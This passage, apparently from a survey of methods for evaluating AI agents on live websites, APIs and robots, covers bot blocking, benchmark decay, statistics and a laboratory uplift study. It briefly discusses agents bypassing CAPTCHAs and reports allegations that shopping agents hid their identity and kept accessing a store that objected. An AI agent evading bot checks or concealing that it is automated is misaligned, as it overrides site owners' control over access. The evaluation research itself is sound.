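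The success rate stayed at 75% only because the agent did as well on the newly opened sites as on the others. Excluding blocked runs assumes that the agent would have succeeded at the same rate on the blocked sites, which may not be true. If the sites that refuse agents are mainly shops and travel companies with complicated calendars, the agent might have done worse there. Without that assumption, the first day's results show only that the agent would have completed between 60 and 80 of the 100 tasks if every site had let it in.

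The choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. In the table, websites refuse agent A on 20 tasks but agent B on only 5.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks blocked | 20 | 5 |
| Tasks completed | 60 of 80 | 66 of 95 |
| Score if blocks count as failures | 60% | 66% |
| Score if blocks are excluded | 75% | 69% |

B looks better by one method and A by the other. A company choosing an agent to use as it stands may reasonably prefer B, because the company gains nothing from a task the agent can't start. A researcher comparing how well the two agents handle web pages should look only at tasks where neither was blocked. Both need the numbers of completed, failed and blocked runs, which a single percentage doesn't show.

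Counting blocks as failures also rewards developers for making agents that get past them. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to bypass CAPTCHAs on their own. An agent that stops and tells the user when a site refuses it has arguably behaved correctly, so an evaluator who wants to encourage this needs a category for it separate from failure.

Evaluators need to set the rule for retries before the test. If they look for signs of blocking only after an agent fails, they will give extra attempts to failures and none to successes, which biases the score upwards. The competition that Han entered was stricter than Emergence WebVoyager and let nobody restart a task once it had begun. That treats every agent alike, but the score then depends on how the websites behaved during one run.

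Even with a rule, some cases are hard to classify. An agent that reloads a page thirty times may exceed a rate limit that a more careful agent would not have reached, so the agent is partly responsible for the website's refusal. If evaluators record when the block occurred and what the agent did just before it, other people can at least check how they classified it.

### Why nobody can replay a silent check

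Many websites use silent bot checks, which score each session's risk in real time without showing a puzzle, so they don't appear in a screenshot as a CAPTCHA would. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found one such check, reCAPTCHA v3, on 67% of the roughly 36,000 popular sites where it detected any of four common bot-checking services.

An evaluator can record the pages that a website sends during a visit and show them to another agent later, but she can't record the check that decides whether to admit a visitor. The checking service scores each session on its own computers, using information about that session and rules that it can change at any time. The recording contains only the result, so every agent that visits the replay will be admitted or refused as the original visitor was, however differently it behaves.

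Evaluators can't reset a website's bot check between agents because they don't control what the site stores about earlier visits. The first agent's behaviour may therefore affect how the site treats the second. Evaluators may also not know that a check took place, since a refusal can look like an ordinary error or a request to log in. A blocking rate therefore describes one set-up over a particular period, and other groups should not expect to reproduce it exactly.

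### Permission to test

Unlike with a sealed code test, an evaluator using a live website has to consider whether its owner allows automated visitors, even if nothing technically stops them. Many sites set rules for this in their terms of service, the contract people accept when they open an account or use the site.

The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows that the law is unsettled in the United States. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone and by refusing to stop. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, soon put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots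 Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It reached the same result under California's equivalent law.

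The court limited its decision to that question and did not create a general right to use agents. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon sought a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026).

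Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon also objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

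The ruling gives evaluators little reassurance. An evaluator who runs fifty browsers on rented machines is probably the user, as the court used the term, but it is still unclear whether the website has authorised her visits. She may also have accepted terms that prohibit them. A website can also refuse an agent, as Muse's users discovered, regardless of whether courts hold the agent's maker liable under hacking law.

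An agent can identify itself, for example by including its name with every request. The site's owner can then apply a policy to it and leave test visits out of the site's statistics. Identification also makes the agent easy to refuse, so a benchmark that requires it may have more blocked runs. This is a drawback, but it reflects the access that an openly identified agent would get in actual use. Evaluators should report whether the agent identified itself, because two otherwise identical tests could have very different blocking rates.

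She can also ask the website's owner for permission, which is the clearest solution legally and may provide more stable access. But the owner may exempt the agent from checks that customers' agents would face. The score would then measure what the agent can do once a website has let it in.

Xu and colleagues began with 139 heavily visited websites and excluded those that block automated visitors or require a login, which left 108. They did this because blocked runs would mix up access problems with the agent's ability. The exclusion makes the results easier to interpret, but limits the test to the more open part of the web. The remaining websites may also start blocking agents later.

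### Keeping a live test usable

Relative dates are the easiest fix. They keep travel tasks from expiring, and everyone who uses the same script gets dates equally far ahead. The difficulty can still vary with the day the script is run. If it runs on 25 May, a date twenty days ahead is in June and may need one more click in the calendar than it would if the script ran on 5 May. The new dates can also fall on a holiday when most hotels are full. Converting a task to relative dates may change it slightly too, as with the Bali stay, which went from three nights to four.

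Time-stamped evidence helps when website content changes. Han recommends that benchmark creators store each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the page it came from. A later evaluator whose agent gives a different answer can then check whether the website has changed or the agent has misread it. The screenshot may also show which definition the original answer used. Saving the agent's final screen is equally useful, because it can show that the agent's answer was correct that day even if it differs from the stored one. Someone still has to review the evidence for every disputed run, and it can't fix tasks that have become impossible.

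Running every test from the same country removes many differences in language, layout and consent banners. Pages can still differ, because websites also personalise what they show and try new designs on some visitors. A result from the United States may be weak evidence of how well the agent handles a German shop and its cookie banner. A group that cares about both countries needs to test in both and report the scores separately.

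Time matters in the same way as location. Xu and colleagues prepared and ran each task within about a week and avoided content likely to change quickly. They advise others to report the evaluation date with the score. The short interval protected their results but not those of a group that uses the benchmark a year later. That group can still compare two agents fairly by running both on the same tasks during the same hours from the same place. Neither score will be reproducible, but changes in the websites should affect the two agents about equally.

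When a task becomes impossible, the benchmark's maintainers have to remove or replace it. Replacing it keeps the benchmark at full size and up to date, but new scores are then no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. For example, if an agent completed 70 of 100 tasks last year and the maintainers have since replaced 20 of them, a new agent that completes 78 may be better, or the new tasks may be easier. To find out, the maintainers would have to run the old agent on the new tasks, which is often impossible because companies withdraw old models and products. Epoch AI found that OSWorld's maintainers had changed another 10% or so of task instructions since the July 2025 repair, and warned that fixing impossible tasks can make models appear to have improved.

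Akkil and colleagues would prefer maintainers to formally remove impossible tasks and recalculate every earlier score without them. This requires no new runs if the result for each task has been published, because anyone can then work out how the old agent did on the 80 remaining tasks. Those 80 still provide a valid comparison even if the maintainers add 20 new tasks and report a separate score for the full set.

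But the surviving tasks become less representative over time. Questions about fixed facts last longest, and a model can often answer these without using the website at all. Tasks that involve prices, availability and bookings go stale first, although they are closer to the work people want agents to do. After several years of removals, comparisons over time would rely increasingly on the least informative tasks.

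## Live APIs and online accounts

An agent that uses a service through its API doesn't have to interpret a page layout or click through a calendar. Google Drive's API, for example, has a command for creating a file that works the same way even if Google moves the buttons on its website. But the files are still on Google's computers, which evaluators can't copy, inspect or wipe. They can do only what Google allows with a customer account.

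### One run, from sign-up to clean-up

Suppose a task asks an agent to find three unpaid invoices in a mailbox, save them to an online folder and email a summary to an accountant. In a sealed test, the invoices are files in a system image, and a folder that collects messages stands in for the accountant. With live services, the evaluator first has to open an account. Companies check new customers to keep out spammers, so she may need a phone number not already used for several other accounts. She may also need a payment card, even for a free trial, and the trial may expire before she finishes testing.

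Next she needs credentials, which prove to the service that a program may use the account. The simplest kind is an API key, a long secret string that the program sends with each request. Many services instead use OAuth, in which the account holder approves the program on a web page. The program then receives an access token, which often expires within hours, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. When the refresh token expires, the account holder has to sign in again.

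OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline* shows how much work a single service can require. The evaluator registers a blank Google account, turns off two-step verification and saves the password in a settings file so that the set-up program can log in. She then creates a Google Cloud project, switches on the Drive API, fills in a consent screen, downloads a credentials file and approves the first request by hand. If she forgets to publish the project, the refresh token expires after seven days and the tasks stop working, even though neither they nor the agent has changed.

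A login can fail even with the correct credentials. Google may require a phone code when the account logs in from a new device or network address, and sometimes it requires proof of identity that a blank account can't provide. The evaluator then has to reset the password from the device she used to register the account. OSWorld has no permanent fix and advises against changing devices often. That advice is hard to follow if the evaluator resets the desktop by creating a new cloud machine for every run, because Google may treat each machine as a new device.

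Most evaluations therefore leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, according to Epoch AI, and *OSWorld* asks only that evaluators say so. Leaving them out makes little difference to the score. For example, an agent that completes 325 of the other 361 tasks scores 90.0% without the Google Drive tasks and between 88.1% and 90.2% with them. It matters more that the test no longer covers work in a real Google Drive account.

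Once the account works, the evaluator has to seed it with the content the task needs. A mailbox containing only three invoices would make the example task trivial. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025), which presents the Toolathlon benchmark, argues that a realistic Gmail inbox would require hundreds of Google accounts for each group running the test, because the messages must come from many senders. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, since Gmail's API can insert a message into a mailbox without anyone sending it. But the invented senders of those messages would have no mailboxes, so a grader couldn't check what they received when the agent replied.

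After each run, the evaluator deletes what the agent created and restores what it changed. She has to find those changes through the API, which may not reveal all of them. Deleted files may stay in a trash folder where the next agent can find them, and she can't recall an email the agent has sent. Using a new account for every run would avoid leftovers, but each account would have to pass the service's identity checks.

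### Request limits

Most APIs and many websites have rate limits. Suppose 50 agents run in parallel and each makes 6 calls a minute, for a total of 300. If the service accepts only 100 calls a minute, a ten-minute test takes about half an hour.

That assumes the scaffold holds back the extra calls until the service will accept them. If it sends them anyway, the service refuses two out of three, usually with error code 429, and each refusal can use up one of the agent's turns. An agent that makes one call per turn and needs 20 successful calls would take about 60 turns. One that needs 40 would take about 120, but many benchmarks, including Toolathlon, stop an agent after 100. It would be recorded as having run out of turns, although it might have finished easily if it had run alone.

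Running 16 agents at a time would keep the total at 96 calls a minute, and the whole batch would take about as long as with a queue. Seeding the mailboxes also counts towards the limit. Putting 200 messages in each of 50 mailboxes takes 10,000 requests, at one per message. At 100 requests a minute, seeding would take 100 minutes before any agent could start.

Some evaluators spread their calls over several credentials. The software EvalSys maintains for the MCPMark benchmark lets users list several GitHub tokens for this purpose. Using tokens from separate accounts raises the total allowance if the service counts requests per account, but may add nothing if it counts them per organisation or network address. Taskade, a work-management service, advises customers who reach its limit to run fewer requests at once, because more tokens won't help.

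### Graders that read too early

In a sealed test, the grader can read a file as soon as the agent saves it. A large online service may keep copies of its data on many computers, and a change can take time to reach them all. Search results often lag further because the service updates its search index separately. If the grader opens the invoice folder one second after the agent finishes, it may receive an old copy without the new files and wrongly record a failure.

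The grader can keep checking until the files appear or a deadline passes. When it checks that something is absent, such as a second email to the accountant, it has to wait until the deadline because the email might still appear. Delays can also make a reset incomplete, since a file that the evaluator has just deleted may still appear in the next agent's search.

Work that an agent starts can continue after the agent has stopped. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the agent sets up automatic code checks on GitHub. GitHub runs the checks on its own computers, so a grader that needs the results has to wait for them to finish.

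Toolathlon's graders look up some answers, such as train times, because these can change. This keeps the task usable for longer than a stored answer would. But if the timetable changes between the agent's search and the grader's, the grader may reject an answer that was correct when the agent gave it.

### How ToolBench decayed

ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, drew on more than 16,000 live APIs, whose providers could change or close them. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran some of ToolBench's agents months after its release. On one group of tasks, the success rate of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use these APIs, fell from 57% to 34% with a method that let it go back and try other routes, and from 25% to 15% with one that held it to a single line of reasoning. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point with the first method and six with the second.

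Guo and colleagues then tested the APIs themselves. Only 44.4% of calls succeeded, while 49.2% failed because the API was unavailable and 6.4% because they lacked authorisation. This failure rate overstates how many APIs had decayed, because 4,247 of the 8,095 "unavailable" results came from errors in processing the benchmark's own documentation, which Guo and colleagues have since fixed. Excluding those results, about 60% of calls succeeded.

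The other 40% are still a serious problem. They include 2,426 connection failures, 1,058 authorisation failures, 591 apparent changes to what a request must contain, and 583 APIs that could not be found. Not all of these failures were permanent, since the connection failures include time-outs and exceeded request limits, which might have cleared by the next day.

The grader was unreliable too. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to judge both whether a task was solvable and whether the agent had solved it. When Guo and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent three times, its score ranged from 46.5% to 55%. This variation could explain the smaller changes in the rerun, but probably not ToolLLaMA's 23-point fall.

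StableToolBench replaces the live APIs with a server that first looks for a stored response to exactly the same request. If there is none, the server calls the real API. If that call fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The server stores the new response for later agents.

When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools, GPT-4's score barely changed, going from 69.7% to 69.9%. The stored responses covered about 97% of requests from agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill the store, but between 76% and 91% of requests from newer models. A future agent that uses the tools in unexpected ways would therefore depend more on made-up responses.

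A human judge found that 90% of a sample of 50 simulated responses reasonably followed the documentation. But the simulator is instructed to report no errors and to return useful content, so agents get no practice in handling a refusal. It also receives only the current request, the documentation and the examples, so its responses can contradict earlier ones. This matters little for a weather report, where any reasonable temperature will do, but it would matter a great deal in the invoice task, where the agent could save a file, list the folder and find the file missing.

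GPT-4 Turbo was also a live service that OpenAI could alter or withdraw. *StableToolBench*'s successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), trains a dedicated model to imitate more than 7,000 APIs. Evaluators with their own copy of such a model can keep the simulator fixed, but its responses will gradually become outdated as the real services change.

### Tests built on the Model Context Protocol

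Many newer tests use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent a list of tools, such as "create page" or "search issues", and turns each tool call into a request that the service can process. Evaluators no longer have to write a separate connection for every agent and service, but they still need accounts with the services and must stay within their request limits.

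Toolathlon and MCPMark both combine live services with software that the evaluator runs herself.

| | Toolathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 108 tasks, 32 MCP servers | 127 tasks, 5 MCP servers |
| Live services with tools for making changes | GitHub, Notion, Snowflake, and Google Calendar, Forms, Sheets and Cloud | GitHub and Notion |
| Main software run locally | Email, course administration, an online shop, office files | Files, a database, a browser with prepared web pages |
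| Seeding | Scripts or prepared files for 72 tasks | Notion templates, copies of GitHub projects, sample files and databases |
| Reset | Scripts clear and refill the starting state | Software restores the starting state after each run |

Toolathlon also connects to 13 live services, such as maps and share prices, through tools that only read data. These services need little resetting, but their answers can change. For email and online shopping, Li and colleagues replaced Gmail with the open-source mail program Poste.io and Shopify with WooCommerce, so they can create dozens of accounts without identity checks. However, an agent that does well with Poste.io hasn't had to deal with Gmail's sign-in checks or request limits.

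Local software reduces the work but doesn't remove it. Each Toolathlon task took 4 to 6 hours to build, followed by about 5 hours for each round of checking. Every task runs in its own container, but the mail server and other applications run outside those containers, so the project's instructions, HKUST-NLP's *The Tool Decathlon*, call for restarting those applications before each formal parallel evaluation.

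If two agents use the same folder in a live account, one can delete an invoice while the other is looking for it, and the grader can't easily tell which agent was responsible. For this reason, OSWorld doesn't publish a shared Google account. Separate folders within one account reduce interference, but the agents still share its settings and often its request limit.

Toolathlon's developers offer another solution, a public evaluation service with all the accounts already set up. It runs one job at a time, so outside groups have to queue. According to EvalScope's *Toolathlon*, a network address can use 180 minutes in 24 hours before a limit of three requests applies. A full evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 70 minutes, so a group could run roughly three a day at that speed. The group also has to give the service access to its model's responses. A group that hosts the test itself has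 to register the accounts and obtain the credentials, because the published container image doesn't include them.

Setting up test data on a live service can disturb people outside the test. MCPMark's GitHub tasks start from copies of real open-source projects, including discussions that mention people by username. When some evaluators made these copies public, GitHub notified the original authors, according to *MCPMark*, Klavis AI's copy of the benchmark's software and instructions. The software now adds random characters to the usernames and blocks imports of the projects into public repositories.

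MCP servers also change. In January 2026, MCPMark's maintainers fixed the versions of its GitHub and Notion servers, noting that Notion's new version 2.0 had many bugs. This keeps the tools the same, but the services behind them can still change. Notion no longer actively maintains the open-source server that MCPMark uses, and recommends its own hosted server instead. The old server may stop working when Notion changes its API, but an evaluator who switches to the hosted one can't control when its tools change.

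In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the best model, GPT-5, completed 76% of the database tasks but only 48% of the GitHub tasks and 42% of the Notion tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that models are trained less on remote services because records of real use are expensive to collect. The experiments don't test this explanation, and the tasks differ between services. Models also didn't always do better on local software. GPT-5 scored 43% on the browser tasks, below its GitHub score, and Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better on Notion than on local files.

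MCP-Universe, also from 2025, has 231 tasks on 11 servers. In papers on competing benchmarks, Li and colleagues classify it as using real software without preparing a starting state, and Wu and colleagues say its tasks mostly involve reading data. Reading tasks are easier to repeat because there is little data to seed or clean up, but they reveal less about whether an agent can safely change someone's records.

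Eigent AI's *Toolathlon-GYM* (2026) replaces all live services with a local database of invented or adapted records, which its 503 tasks use. Each parallel run gets its own copy of the database. This solves the problems of credentials, request limits and shared accounts, but the agent works in a much simpler world, where the rail service, for example, has eight trains.

### What a vendor's test mode leaves out

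Some companies offer a test mode, a separate version of their service in which actions have no real consequences. The payments company Stripe, for example, gives developers some card numbers that always succeed and others that are always refused for a particular reason, and no money moves. An evaluator can therefore make a payment fail for the same reason in every run. The agent still has to use the right commands, supply valid credentials and understand the replies.

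Test modes leave out much of what depends on other people and institutions. When an agent makes a test payment, no bank checks it for fraud and no real customer disputes the charge. A successful test payment therefore shows that the agent can use the payment API, but not that a bank would accept the same payment. The test account may also have no history, and its request limits may differ from those of a live account.

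One of MCPMark's login tasks has a similar limitation. The page uses Turnstile, a bot check from the internet company Cloudflare, but the check is labeled "Testing only". OpenAI's o3 completed the task, while Grok 4 entered the username and password but did not get past the check. The task tests whether an agent can handle the extra step in the form, but it provides little evidence about whether Cloudflare would admit the agent to a real site.

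GitHub's *Measuring what matters* describes an offline evaluation that uses no accounts. Each request, such as merging a particular set of code changes, is paired with the tool and details the model should choose. The test only compares the model's choices with the expected ones, so there is no account data to set up or reset. It can show that a model confuses two similar tools, but not whether the model would recover if GitHub rejected the merge.

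An evaluator can combine these methods. For the invoice task, she might make 200 runs on a local mail server and ten on real Gmail accounts. Ten runs are too few for a precise success rate, but they can reveal failures that the local server doesn't reproduce.

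## Physical trials: robots, laboratories and shops

When a test involves a drawer, a towel or a fridge full of drinks, somebody has to put things back in person. Cleaning up ten Gmail accounts after a test is tedious, but an evaluator can do it from her desk.

As with the suitcase in the hotel example, she can't do this with a snapshot. Some tests also use up their materials. One task at the Toyota Research Institute is to core and slice an apple, so every run needs a new one.

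Physical trials also happen in real time, and renting more computers doesn't make a robot arm close a drawer faster. Running more trials per day usually requires more people as well as more arms. Those people work near moving machinery or handle hazardous materials, so they need training and a quick way to stop a trial.

### One trial with a robot arm

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a robot arm can put a mug on a coaster. The model that controls the arm, which roboticists call a policy, takes in camera images and usually a written instruction, and produces a stream of movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a model trained on images and text and then learn from recordings of people steering robots.

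To test whether a robot arm can put a mug on a coaster, an operator first checks the cameras. The policy was trained on images taken from particular camera positions, so if someone has knocked a camera, the arm may reach a few centimetres to one side of the mug. She then places the mug and coaster, starts the policy and keeps a hand near the emergency stop. The run ends when the mug is on the coaster, when time runs out or when the arm is about to break something. She has to decide whether a mug hanging half off the coaster counts as a success. Then she retrieves the mug, returns the arm to its starting position and sets up the next run.

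At each of these steps she can favour one policy without meaning to, for example by placing the mug a little closer to the arm. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team took unusual care to prevent this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team tested whether a policy first trained on hundreds of tasks does better than one trained on a single task. It ran 1,800 real-world trials on eight tasks, from putting a kiwi in the centre of a table to installing a bicycle rotor. Each policy got 50 trials per task in each set of conditions.

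Operators positioned the objects using a screen that laid the live camera image over a picture of the required arrangement, moving things until the two matched. They then tried every policy on that arrangement, in random order, before setting up the next, so any fading of the light during the afternoon affected all the policies about equally. The operators also didn't know which policy was running, so they couldn't judge a favourite more leniently.

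Evaluators scored each trial by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with 2.3% of the verdicts on success and 6.3% of the individual answers. A follow-up on training data, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), thanks five people for checking the quality of its evaluations and three for running them and collecting data, which is more people than most robotics groups can spare for this work.

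Matching each arrangement to a picture also slowed every trial, which made the evaluations harder to repeat. After they were finished, the Toyota team discovered a coding error that had put some of the training data on the wrong scale. With a sealed code test, the team could have retrained the model and repeated everything over a weekend. Repeating the real-world trials would have cost too much, so the published real-world scores come from the model trained with the error. The team ran a smaller check in simulation instead, where the error made little difference in ordinary conditions but the corrected model did better in unfamiliar ones.

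### Why ten trials are too few

Suppose the arm puts the mug on the coaster in 7 of 10 trials. The evaluator wants to know how often it would succeed over thousands of trials. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that rate, using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of experiments. For 7 successes in 10, Wilson's formula, a standard choice for proportions, gives about 40% to 89%. The policy might therefore fail more often than it succeeds, or only about one time in nine.

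With 35 successes in 50 trials, the range narrows to about 56% to 81%. Running five times as many trials roughly halves the uncertainty, because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

Comparing two policies takes more trials still, since both rates are uncertain. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each policy needs is approximately

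n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power). The table shows the result for four pairs of policies, assuming each trial takes five minutes, including the reset.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Time per policy |
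|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | about 36 | 3 hours |
| 70% and 90% | about 59 | 5 hours |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 | 24 hours |
| 70% and 75% | about 1,250 | 104 hours |

Distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one on a single task takes about three working days of trials per policy. With 50 trials per policy, an evaluator would detect that difference only about one time in five. When she did, she would overestimate it, because the measured gap must reach about 17 points to be statistically significant.

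Sample sizes of 50 are already larger than usual in robotics. The Toyota team warns that many papers in the field may be measuring statistical noise, since it could detect several effects in its own experiments only with larger samples and careful tests.

Partial credit can provide more information from each trial. The team used five long real-world tasks that were new to the pretrained model. It could distinguish the two kinds of policy on two tasks when it counted only complete successes, and on four when it compared the share of steps completed. On one task, setting a breakfast table, the policy trained on a single task never succeeded, so its success rate alone was not enough to tell how far it got.

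Testing both policies on the same arrangements may also let the evaluator run fewer trials than the table suggests. If both fail on a mug at the far edge of the workspace, for example, that pair of trials doesn't distort the comparison.

Even 50 trials of a policy test only one trained copy, and training the same design again can produce a better or worse one. The Toyota team didn't measure this variation because training and testing enough copies would have been very expensive. Trials from a single afternoon also share lighting and camera positions, so an evaluator learns less from 50 of them than from 50 spread over several weeks.

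### A robot that resets its own test

The simplest way to run more trials is to automate them. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating one policy, OpenVLA, against its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour. In the paper's system, a robot arm attempts the task, one model assesses the result, and a separate policy resets the scene.

In Zhou and colleagues' system, preparing a new task takes one to three hours of human work. For a drawer-opening task, someone first steers the arm for less than ten minutes to collect about 1,000 images of open and closed drawers, which are used to train a model to detect whether the drawer is open. An operator then spends up to two hours recording about 100 demonstrations of the reset to train the reset policy, starting from positions like those in which successful and failed trials end. Another model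 checks whether the reset worked and triggers a second attempt if it didn't. Software keeps the arm inside a fixed area and restarts failed motors, and if the system is still stuck, it messages a person on call.

In one 24-hour period, a single arm completed about 850 trials and needed help three times, usually because someone had to put an object back or the arm had collapsed onto the table. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this took about three minutes of human time, compared with 16 hours to run the same trials by hand. That estimate leaves out the inconvenience of being on call all night, and the arm sits idle until someone arrives. Elsewhere, the paper gives a lower throughput of 500 trials a day, but at that rate the 290 trials listed in the table would still take only about 14 hours.

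The scores closely matched those from tests that people ran, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is perfect) across six policies and five tasks. Zhou and colleagues found the main weakness when they examined 50 trials of a task in which the arm puts a plastic eggplant in a sink. Three trials were false successes, which they traced to failed resets. An eggplant left in the sink from the previous trial looks just like one the policy has put there. Leftover files can cause the same error in a sealed code test.

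The hardware also changed during testing. Zhou and colleagues tested one policy on the same drawer nine times in a row, with 50 trials each. The first seven scores stayed within about ten points of their average, but after roughly eight hours the motors overheated and the scores began to drift. A policy tested in the evening would have looked worse than an identical one tested in the morning. The arm now rests for 20 minutes every six hours.

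Motor failures during a trial are harder to handle. AutoEval discards the trial and repeats it, as an evaluator would after an infrastructure failure. But many of these failures happen because the arm, which the policy controls, has hit something hard. A clumsy policy could therefore have some of its worst trials removed from its score. AutoEval's reports list how often the motors needed restarting, so readers can at least see when this might have happened.

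Automatic resets also limit the tests to tasks a robot can undo. A robot can close a drawer it has opened or unfold a cloth, but it can't put a sliced apple back together. All the tests took place on small tables under constant lighting, which makes them easier to repeat but provides little evidence of how the robots would perform in a home kitchen.

### Blind comparisons in many places

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings instead of standardizing every trial. The evaluators worked at seven institutions and all used the same model of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server assigned an evaluator two policies, which ran on remote computers so that she couldn't tell which they were. She tried both on the same task, with the objects in closely matching positions, then scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and explained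 which she preferred and why. She could move the robot to another room and invent a new task for the next comparison.

Only the two runs within a comparison had to match, so nobody needed to recreate a Berkeley tabletop in Montreal. The cost is that evaluators can't read a success rate directly from the results, because one may have chosen easy tasks and another hard ones. They have to work out a ranking from who beat whom. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each policy an ability score and assumes that

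probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give each policy a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the better policy about 73%. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of tasks, since a task that defeats both policies reveals little about which is better.

Evaluators collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the five policies left out of each comparison on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed with the ranking from all the runs more closely than did the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy made 44 attempts at 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

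The conventional test was at a disadvantage, however, because the exhaustive ranking came from the same tasks, rooms and evaluators as the paired comparisons, whereas the 17 fixed tasks were different. The result shows that a few comparisons can substitute for many from the same network, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in other settings. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to explaining why a policy fails, because evaluators change the task, lighting and objects at once.

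Letting strangers submit policies is risky because a bad one can wreck an expensive robot arm. Before a new policy joins the pool, a specially trained evaluator tries it on a few tasks, ready to intervene. To encourage evaluators to keep contributing, the network gives them a credit for each comparison they run, which they can use for a comparison involving their own policy.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger successor that pays its evaluators, collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in the 41 days ending on 28 October 2026. The sites included homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and food courts and libraries. Up to 30 full-time operators ran four kinds of robot, from a cheap desktop arm to a walking humanoid. The comparisons and a separate set of trials on fixed tasks total nearly 14,000 runs. If all 30 operators had worked every day, each would have averaged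 about 11 runs a day. AutoEval's single arm completed 850 a day, but it stayed at one table and was not given new tasks.

Five of the eight systems were specialised robot policies. The other three were general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled the robots as agents. In 901 comparisons between the two groups, the general-purpose models made more progress in 394 and the specialised policies in 265, with 242 ties. No system had a success rate above 13% in any of the six task categories.

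Nguyen and colleagues also measured how many comparisons a stable ranking needs. Random samples of about 1,120 comparisons ordered 90% of system pairs the same way as the full data, while 95% agreement required about 4,750. Choosing the most informative pairs to compare reached 90% agreement with 400 to 500 comparisons. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because each sample is part of the full data and must agree with it completely once it is large enough.

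A tougher check was to split the sites randomly into two groups and rank the systems separately in each. For two of the robots, the two rankings matched on the order of about 85% of pairs. For the cheap desktop arm, they matched on only 59%, where chance would give 50%. Someone choosing a policy for that arm could therefore get a quite different recommendation if the tests were run at different sites.

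The trials on fixed tasks show how safety affects a score. Each policy was supposed to attempt each task 25 times, after training on 100 demonstrations of it. Operators stopped one policy after a single attempt at a drawer task and another after nine attempts at a microwave task, because continuing was unsafe. The scores count the 40 remaining attempts as failures. That is reasonable for a buyer, who couldn't use such a policy anyway, but a reader who sees only "0%" would not know that 24 of the 25 drawer attempts never happened.

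### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Evaluators who want to measure how much a model helps people do physical work have to recruit, pay, train and supervise those people as well as maintain the equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually large study of this kind. It tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused to make dangerous viruses, because models that score well on written biology questions may not be useful at a laboratory bench.

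They recruited 153 adults in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, through advertisements at universities, on social media and at community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. They completed safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

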